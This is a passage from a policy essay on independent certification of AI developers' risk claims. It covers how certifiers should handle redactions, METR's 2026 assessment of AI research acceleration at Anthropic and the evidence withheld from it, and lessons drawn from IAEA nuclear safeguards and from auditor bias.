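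METR called its decisions about which cuts were relevant enough to mention subjective. Judging cuts by their importance to the conclusions is difficult because a broad conclusion can hold despite a lot of unfavorable evidence. Suppose the public evidence makes Calder 90% confident that Harrow 2 is below the danger threshold. Northfield cuts five passages, each of which would reduce the odds of that by a fifth. Any one of them would lower Calder's confidence to about 88%, and all five would lower it to about 75%. Calder could write "probably below the threshold" in every case and truthfully add that no single cut was important to this conclusion. But a regulator that requires extra safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 20% would require them if it knew what all five passages said, and would not require them based on the public evidence alone.

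A certifier should judge redactions as accountants judge errors, all together and by their effect on a *reader's* decision.

The certifier may also have based its conclusion on evidence other than the developer's argument, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research. If a developer redacted the passage that exposed the weakest step in such an argument, the redaction would be unimportant to the certifier's conclusion about risk but very important to a conclusion about the developer's reasoning. A redaction summary should therefore cover each conclusion separately.

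A certifier can also test its judgement about whether the redactions matter. Calder could give the public text to two biologists who haven't seen the redacted passages and ask them how likely the model is to be below the threshold. If they answered 90% and staff who had read the full text answered 75%, the redactions would matter, even if the staff had thought they didn't. The comparison would be rough with so few people, but it would cost little, and Calder could publish both figures.

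Some people want to rely less on evaluators' judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that society can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, observes that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify. This objection is weaker for a count of 76 solved tasks, because Calder needs little judgement to decide whether a redacted transcript would change the count.

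### Describing a cut without giving it away

Describing every redaction would make a vague summary more specific, but a description can reveal what the developer was trying to protect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without disclosing sensitive information.

Sometimes readers can work out a redacted score by subtraction. Suppose Northfield redacts the score on the 40 tasks that involve modifying viruses, because attackers could learn from it where the model is most useful. If Calder reports 76 successes on all 200 tasks and 58 on the other 160, anybody can calculate that the model solved 18 of the 40. Calder would have to withhold the second figure as well, although it is harmless on its own.

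Confirming that a trade secret exists may be enough to help competitors. If Calder wrote that Northfield had removed "a training method that halved the number of refusals", competitors would learn that such a method is possible and worth looking for. If Calder wrote only "a training method", they would learn much less, but the public would also be much less able to judge whether the cut matters.

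The certifier's silence can leak information too. If Calder describes harmless cuts in detail and becomes vague about one, readers will guess that this is the one that matters. It would do better to use the same short form for every cut, with categories that it and Northfield agreed before anybody knew the results. If Northfield had used its right to cut text from the Harrow 2 statement, Calder could have written:

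> Northfield cut four passages from this statement. Three contained hazardous biology and one a trade secret. We agree with these labels. Taken together, the passages made us slightly less confident that the model is below the threshold, but did not change our conclusion about the score. We asked Northfield to restore part of one passage, and it refused.

This reveals no biology or training method. It covers all four of METR's tests, assesses the cuts together, indicates whether the missing evidence is favorable or unfavorable, and records a disagreement that Calder lost. Northfield might object to the sentence about confidence because it hints at bad news. Calder should therefore negotiate the right to include it before the work begins, when neither side knows whether it will help or hurt.

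Calder need not qualify its conclusion even when redaction is heavy, because it has read everything. But if the cuts would leave readers with a false impression that no summary could correct, Calder should refuse to sign. Readers will learn of the refusal only if the contract lets Calder announce it.

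## The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic: conclusions public, evidence withheld

In November 2026, after an autumn of work, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was doing research. Anthropic had cut most of the best evidence for this conclusion before publication. The finding matters because, if each model helps to build the next, a company's models may improve faster than outsiders can assess them.

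### Eleven weeks of access

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR took no payment. It is funded by donations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it access and free tokens. METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse the data.

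METR called its access unprecedented, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR saw measurements from the main stages of training, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. By October, six METR employees had workspace and company equipment at Anthropic's offices, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

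But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR could therefore reanalyse the scores Anthropic gave it for those models but could not rerun the tests, so it might not have noticed a mistake in how Anthropic produced the scores.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not hiding a known finding, but readers know about the check only because METR disclosed it. METR also disclosed that one team member had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

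### About twice as fast

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and answers that testers can grade. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the conclusion.

The published case relies mainly on a benchmark trend. The research group Epoch AI designed an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

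| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up over the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including the redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Same scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what the public evidence can show than the 95% interval, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If the true figure is 1.1, Anthropic made about 13 months of progress at its old rate in the past year, compared with nearly three years of progress if it is 2.9. Someone with only these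 numbers could reasonably doubt that much had changed.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

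Some inside information did reach the public. METR included unreleased models in the trend, dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz argues that the trend in released models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, but that the internal models rule this out. METR said only that the internal models made a lasting change look more plausible. According to Mowshowitz, the internal models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

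METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

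### What Anthropic cut

METR wrote in its redaction summary that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The gaps in the published evidence are largest for the conclusions that matter most for the future. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but couldn't describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better a company's methods are getting), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause are also missing.

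| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What Anthropic cut |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has roughly doubled | The AECI trend and the alternative analyses | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up | Some staff comments and informal polls | METR's main reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | Very little | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

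The last of these conclusions appears in the account by Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Readers have to trust that METR described the evidence honestly, which few people seem to doubt, and that it judged the evidence well, which requires more trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it. Two honest teams might well read Anthropic's internal charts and disagree about whether the pace of progress had risen by half or doubled, which is not true of a count of solved biology tasks. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

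Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted version, tried to work out how much AI must be speeding up each researcher. The attempt shows how much outsiders have to guess. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the developer's methods. If computing power grew no faster than before, the methods must have improved more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. They would have to improve three times as fast if they had supplied half of the earlier growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they had supplied two-thirds. Cotra's own estimate is also about 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share are uncertain.

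The next step is to get from methods to labour. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments are about equally important to finding better methods, so that

improvement in methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, a two- to threefold improvement requires four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about 10 times as much labour. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said AI made them about 12 times faster, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to that estimate.

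Cotra's calculation is weak support because it relies on polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Cotra also had to assume how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, while METR had seen estimates of the rate. One of the redacted numbers might have confirmed or invalidated the calculation.

### Two versions of the August risk report

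METR published a second report on the same day, a review of the risks of automated research as described in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. This was closer to attestation, because METR had a specific claim to check against private evidence. The claim, in the public version of the risk report, was that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also had the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that Anthropic could have informed readers better by describing the result as about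 two rather than below two.

Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.1. The company did say publicly that it had become less confident in the assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements (Benzinga, 2026). Its private view that the estimate was probably too high also supports the public wording. Even so, readers needed to know that the company's best guess was almost 2 to judge whether it was close to that factor.

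A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. After seeing the private evidence, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The public version alone would have given readers little basis for concluding that a crossing was plausible.

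In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 while finding the evidence for it inadequate. The November disagreement has more practical consequences, because a company that has crossed a threshold may owe the public extra precautions. METR also published its view of the July models late, 16 weeks after the date it covered. If the rate of progress had doubled, Anthropic had by then made another 32 weeks' worth of progress at its old rate.

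People still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. The published figures don't settle this because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. If that rate was 25% higher than METR's baseline, a doubling on METR's measure is only a 1.6-fold increase on Anthropic's.

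The answer changes again if "twice as fast" means twice the speed without AI, which is how Benzinga described the August claim. If progress went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. For AI to double the rate while supplying the same 80% share, progress would have had to reach about 2.7 times its earlier pace. This assumes that AI gave no help before October 2025, so it probably understates AI's effect. A certifier that reports a speed-up should therefore state the baseline as precisely as the size of the speed-up.

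### The Commons committee asks for the rest

On 27 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic asking for the full, unredacted report and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, so Anthropic could not give it to the committee either. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

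White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, had earlier said much the same on X. Anthropic's agreement gives the conclusions some support because the company has seen all the evidence, but it would give them more if they were plainly unwelcome to the company. Rapid progress may bring a company closer to its safety thresholds, but it also appeals to customers and investors, and METR's report came out shortly before Anthropic's planned listing.

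The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied on the same day, also under the title *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that a company could still show it privately to a parliamentary committee. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with one another ahead of public safety.

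Restricted-use reports are based on the same distinction Byrne makes, and Anthropic's stated reason doesn't address it. Members of Parliament don't build AI models, so they could help a rival only by leaking what they read. Each additional reader does increase the risk of a leak, and Anthropic could reasonably ask for a secure reading room like those companies use for other sensitive documents.

A bigger difficulty is that the committee might not learn much from evidence that specialists found ambiguous. It could ask the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, to read the full report and say publicly whether the withheld parts support METR's conclusions. That would give the public a second opinion without releasing the evidence. Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows, following a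 suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper.

### Whether evaluators should publish their evidence

Six weeks before METR published the assessment, Cotra had argued that evaluators should share as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to audit, so Cotra thinks society first needs far more evidence, which outside investigators can help produce by forming and testing hypotheses, as scientists do. Readers of that evidence would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult questions of interpretation.

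Cotra expects publication to help especially with standards. Before companies can agree on how to manage a risk, each needs to know what the others do in enough detail to try it. They learn this mostly from what others publish, because sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Publication would also bring in scientists from outside the industry, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but have much less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do.

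Published evidence would also help people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell whether it investigated well or was too friendly to the company. Cotra concedes that nobody can publish everything. When METR investigated an incident at OpenAI involving the AI company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as someone who had worked on them. The Anthropic assessment falls well short of this. Anthropic had written in October that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", but where the evidence was most informative, the public got mainly the conclusions.

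Anthropic's answer that disclosure would help rivals go faster is hard to dismiss in this case, because evidence of how a company doubled its rate of progress may also show others how to do it. People who worry that AI is advancing too quickly have more reason than most to want such evidence kept secret. Cotra wants companies to learn from one another's publications, which is what Anthropic fears, but they may have different information in mind. Good methods for monitoring AI agents are worth sharing even if training methods should stay secret.

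This defence is stronger for methods than for measurements. A rival would learn much less from an estimate of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving than from the methods themselves, though it might still learn where to invest. Outsiders can't tell how many of the cuts removed methods and how many removed measurements. METR recorded Anthropic's reason but, according to Brinsa, did not endorse it.

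An evaluator that insists on publication could also lose its access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer cuts but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report. While access is voluntary, accepting cuts is reasonable for any single report. It is less reasonable if every evaluator does so every time, because companies then have no reason to offer better terms.

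A conclusion can change minds even when its evidence is withheld. Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, despite not having seen the redacted parts. Mowshowitz, who already believed that progress was accelerating, changed his views only a little, but he observed that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. That makes the finding somewhat more credible, since evaluators are less likely to read an unexpected result into ambiguous charts. But a regulator would have trouble basing a rule on the finding. A law limiting how fast a company could accelerate its research would need a measurement that both the company and the regulator could repeat, and METR's overall figure of 2 depends partly on judgement that nobody outside can reproduce.

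Delayed publication might address some of both sides' concerns. If progress is twice as fast as before, details of last year's training methods should lose their commercial value sooner, and Anthropic could agree to release most of the redacted evidence after a year or two. Meanwhile, METR could write its own forecast for Anthropic's next models, publish a hash of it, and reveal the text once the models are out. Readers would see the evidence about current models too late to act on it, but they would find out whether METR's judgement had been good and could decide how far to trust its next redacted report.

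## Nuclear safeguards: public conclusions from confidential inspections

METR chose its own words for its conclusions about Anthropic and saw only what the company agreed to show it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, works under much firmer rules. Its inspectors have a legal right to enter nuclear sites. They keep nearly everything they see confidential, but the agency publishes its conclusions once a year, using a standard sentence for each group of states.

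### From a declaration to a public sentence

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. It then declares all its nuclear material, describes the facilities that hold it, and reports later changes. The agency's inspectors check these declarations.

At a facility, inspectors compare the operator's books with the declaration and count the items. They weigh or measure some of them, in case a cylinder labelled as uranium is empty or holds something else. They also take samples for laboratory analysis. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. If a seal is unbroken, inspectors can be fairly sure that nobody has opened the container since they last measured its contents. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, collected nearly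 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The agency's analysts then try to balance the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If the result isn't zero, somebody may have taken material, or the measurements may be slightly off. The analysts also compare the declarations with satellite images, published research and information from other governments before the agency reaches a conclusion about each state.

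The agency reports the results to its member governments in the confidential Safeguards Implementation Report and publishes a much shorter Safeguards Statement. The two resemble a SOC 2 and a SOC 3 report, except that governments, rather than customers, read the long version.

Inspectors can't choose to publish more. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, obliges the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". With a few exceptions, the agency may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit, and the Board may publish summarised information about the nuclear material under safeguards if the states concerned agree.

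The Board also decides when to release the agency's reports on countries that cause concern. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, sent it a report on Iran on 4 June 2026, and the Board made the report public on 10 June, although journalists had read a copy on the first day. Neither Iran nor the inspectors had the authority to decide on its release. A similar body could settle disputes over redactions between an AI developer and its certifier, who otherwise have to bargain with each other.

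### How much missing material matters

The agency measures diversion in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235).

The agency also sets a goal for how quickly it should detect the loss of such an amount. For highly enriched uranium the goal is one month, according to an IAEA (2026) report on Iran. It is three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to process much further. The amount corresponds to the materiality threshold in an attestation statement, and the detection time corresponds to the statement's expiry date.

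They also determine how inspectors sample. Suppose a store has 100 cylinders of highly enriched uranium, each containing 5 kg of uranium-235. A state that wanted 25 kg could empty five of them. Inspectors who measured 37 randomly chosen cylinders would have a 91% chance of picking at least one of the five. The state could instead take 250 grams from every cylinder. No cylinder would look empty, so inspectors would have to measure some of them precisely enough to notice that 5% was missing.

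At a large plant, even good measurements may be too imprecise. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the agency can measure it to within 1%, the accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without any wrongdoing. Inspectors at such plants have to rely more on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring than on the yearly balance.

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that a skilled designer could make a bomb with much less material than the agency's published quantities. Still, the agency uses the same figures everywhere, so a sceptic can see what size of diversion it is trying to catch. AI companies mostly set their own danger thresholds, so a reader has to learn a different standard for each company.

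### "Declared" material and "all" material

For most states, the agency reaches one of two conclusions. The narrower one is that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", meaning the state has not diverted the material it told the agency about. The "broader conclusion" is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". To reach it, the agency must also find no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

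A comprehensive safeguards agreement is enough for the narrower conclusion. For the broader one, a state also needs an additional protocol in force, a second agreement that gives the agency more information and access to more places. The IAEA gives these totals in its account of the Safeguards Statement for 2024:

| Agreement in force | Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
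| The same, but the agency was still looking into undeclared material | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement without an additional protocol | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | None | 15 |
| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | The material, facilities and other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
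| Voluntary offer (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards under the rules | 5 |

The broader conclusion gives states a reason to accept more scrutiny. It allows the agency to use "integrated safeguards", which usually means fewer routine inspections of declared material. The United Arab Emirates, which received the conclusion for the fourth year running in the agency's report for 2025, publicised it as the highest level of assurance (Rasheed, 2026, *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*).

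An accountant might object that the broader conclusion is too confident, because no number of inspections can prove that a state has no hidden workshop. The agency looked for signs of undeclared activity and found none, which sounds like limited assurance ("nothing came to our attention"), but it states the result as a positive fact about all the nuclear material in the country.

The last row of the table is the easiest to misread. The United States and Morocco both received the conclusion that material "remained in peaceful activities", but the American conclusion covers only selected civilian facilities in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. An AI developer that chose which of its tests to have certified could likewise receive a conclusion that is accurate but uninformative.

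The 15 states without a conclusion have little or no declared nuclear material. The IAEA explains that they signed an early version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends their duty to send the agency an initial report on all their material. It also suspends some of the agency's rights to inspect. The Board recognised this as a weakness in 2005, yet the agency still drew conclusions for all 189 states under safeguards in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2024 it drew them for only 175 of 190, because it had stopped doing so for states with the old protocol.

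The agency was right to stop drawing those conclusions, since it lacked the access to support them. But the change also means that for years it published reassuring conclusions that it no longer considers well founded. In 2024 six states, including Oman and Saudi Arabia, amended or gave up the old protocol. The agency had been asking states to do this for years, so losing the conclusion may not have been what persuaded them.

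### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed a comprehensive agreement. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared material, mostly reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, using electromagnetic separators and centrifuges. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had not visited in the 1980s. In July 1991 the Board found that Iraq had broken its agreement.

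The agency's narrow conclusion was accurate, but the agency would have reached it whether or not Iraq had a secret programme, so it was almost no evidence on that question. Many people nevertheless took it as reassurance about Iraq as a whole.

The declared material wasn't entirely safe either. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel. It hoped to finish before inspectors, who came about every six months, could notice. The war interrupted the work. The case shows why the one-month goal matters, because material counted correctly at one inspection could be part of a weapon by the next, six months later.

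Iraq's secret programme led the Board to approve the model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts it must report on uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which may remain after a state has moved its equipment.

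A state that wants to hide something can decline to adopt the protocol. It will then not receive the broader conclusion, but neither will many states that are concealing nothing.

### Iran after the inspectors left

Iran has a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol in force. It was one of 31 such states for which the agency concluded that declared material remained in peaceful activities in 2024. On 12 June 2025 the Board nevertheless found Iran in non-compliance, citing its many failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). As with Iraq, the agency could reach a favorable conclusion about Iran's declared material while having serious doubts about the rest.

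Iran rejects those doubts. In a reply that the IAEA circulated as *INFCIRC/1297*, Iran insisted that it had declared everything and objected that the agency relied on unverified intelligence from other countries. Such intelligence can be self-serving, but an agency that used only what a state chose to declare could miss undeclared nuclear work, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors later returned to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. In November, however, Iran ended the agreement that set out inspection procedures. New American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped the inspections again. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September.

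The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the total would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and the unverified 8 kg would contain less than a fifth of one. In June 2026, however, the agency wrote that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile.

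The agency took no position on whether Iran had diverted the uranium, which an accountant would call a disclaimer. It had warned Iran in January that, without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had occurred. By June it said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

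The IAEA has since expressed more concern, mostly because time has passed. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November on an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency had planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. By the November report, 17 months had passed since the agency's last figure for the highly enriched uranium, compared with a goal of one month.

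Indirect evidence has filled little of the gap. Satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they can't show what the vehicles carried. Iran's foreign minister wrote on the day of the first attack that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran would have to declare any transfers, according to the IAEA (2025).

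Iran argues that it can't allow inspections while the United States threatens to attack again. It has also raised concerns about the confidentiality of inspections, after the US offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). An inspector's notes on the uranium's location would help somebody who wanted to bomb it. But the argument is weaker as an excuse for refusing all cooperation, because Iran could file the overdue reports without admitting anybody to a damaged site, and the agency had offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design information at an office in Tehran.

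The IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any council action, so the Arms Control Association considers a response unlikely. The council eventually imposed sanctions after a similar referral in 2006. The agency's inspectors have not yet regained access to Iran, although the agency has a legal right to it.

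Iran's refusal to cooperate has at least been public. The IAEA has published Iran's last known stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram, whereas it covers a state in good standing in the same sentence as dozens of others. Some experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted would do the opposite for AI and publish little about a model once it has crossed a danger threshold. That may be sensible for hazardous details, but not for the certifier's conclusion or a developer's refusal to cooperate.

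### Which parts transfer to AI

AI certifiers have few of the agency's advantages.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI certification in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treaty rights of access | Mostly contracts and voluntary agreements, with some audits required by law |
| Material that inspectors can count | Transcripts, test runs and computer chips, but not a model's abilities |
| Standard wording | None that certifiers share |
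| Funding from member states | Government money for official testers only |
| A board that can refer a breach to the Security Council | No international equivalent |

Of these safeguards, counting material is the hardest to reproduce for AI. A kilogram of uranium can't be in two places, so if it is missing from its recorded location, something is wrong. A developer, however, can copy a model without leaving a gap in any inventory, and can delete a test run that nobody registered. A model's ability in biology can't be inventoried like uranium, because it may rise when somebody finds a better prompt.

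Some proposals for AI verification involve counting the chips that companies use to train models. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the saved copies matched the training runs the developer had declared. The supply of chips would also need tracking so that inspectors knew how many there were.

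Shavit's plan relies on dangerous training runs needing a great many chips, as a bomb needs a significant quantity of uranium. If an undeclared run used 1% of a company's chips and left a trace on each of them, inspectors who examined 299 at random would have a 95% chance of finding it. But running 200 biology tasks takes far less computing, so a sample of chips would almost certainly miss the abandoned run that scored 54%.

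Brundage and colleagues borrowed differently from arms control, giving AAL-4, their highest assurance level, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections that resemble the IAEA's seals and its visits at a day's notice. OpenAI's leaders went further in 2023, suggesting that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems and require audits. Such a body would need an agreement between governments, and none has been negotiated yet.

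Certifiers could agree on standard wording without a treaty. They could use one sentence for a declared result ("the developer scored this run correctly under its published rules") and a broader one for the whole record ("the developer reported every run of this test and scored them all correctly"). In the invented biology case, Northfield would get only the narrower sentence because it refused Calder the logs from before September. A developer that wanted the broader sentence would have to open its records, as states do when they adopt an additional protocol.

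The experience with Iraq suggests that readers may overlook a word like "declared", so certifiers would do better to add "we did not check for other runs" to the narrower sentence.

They could also copy how the agency reports lost access. A developer that ends a contract with a certifier can currently leave the public with an old conclusion and no sign that anything has changed. If the contract allowed it, Calder could publish a notice with the date of its last good evidence: "We last saw Northfield's records on 20 October 2026. Northfield has since ended our access, and we do not know whether our conclusion still holds."

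## Who chooses and pays the certifier

Northfield could end Calder's access because it had hired Calder. A developer usually chooses its own certifier and may also pay it. This can make a favorable statement from the certifier less informative, even if nobody lies.

### Bias without lies

Suppose Harrow 2, when tested well, could solve 52% of tasks like Northfield's 200, slightly over the threshold. Five honest certifiers would still get different scores, because they use different prompts and tools and treat ambiguous answers differently. If their scores are spread around 52% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the lowest of the five will be about 47% on average. If these differences are habitual, Northfield can read the certifiers' earlier reports and hire the most lenient one. Certifiers will also notice that lenient ones get the work, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

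A developer can get a similar result by narrowing the scope, for example to the September run alone. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document in which OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors to examine. Some are awkward for the company, such as whether its training methods reward deception. But OpenAI wrote the list, so an assessor worried about something else has to argue for adding it.

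Certifiers also want companies to invite them back, and METR has acknowledged that its relationships with companies affected its Frontier Risk Report. Some of this influence may be unconscious, so a biased certifier could sincerely deny being biased. Research by Max Bazerman and others suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial however hard they try.

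### The Gujarat experiment

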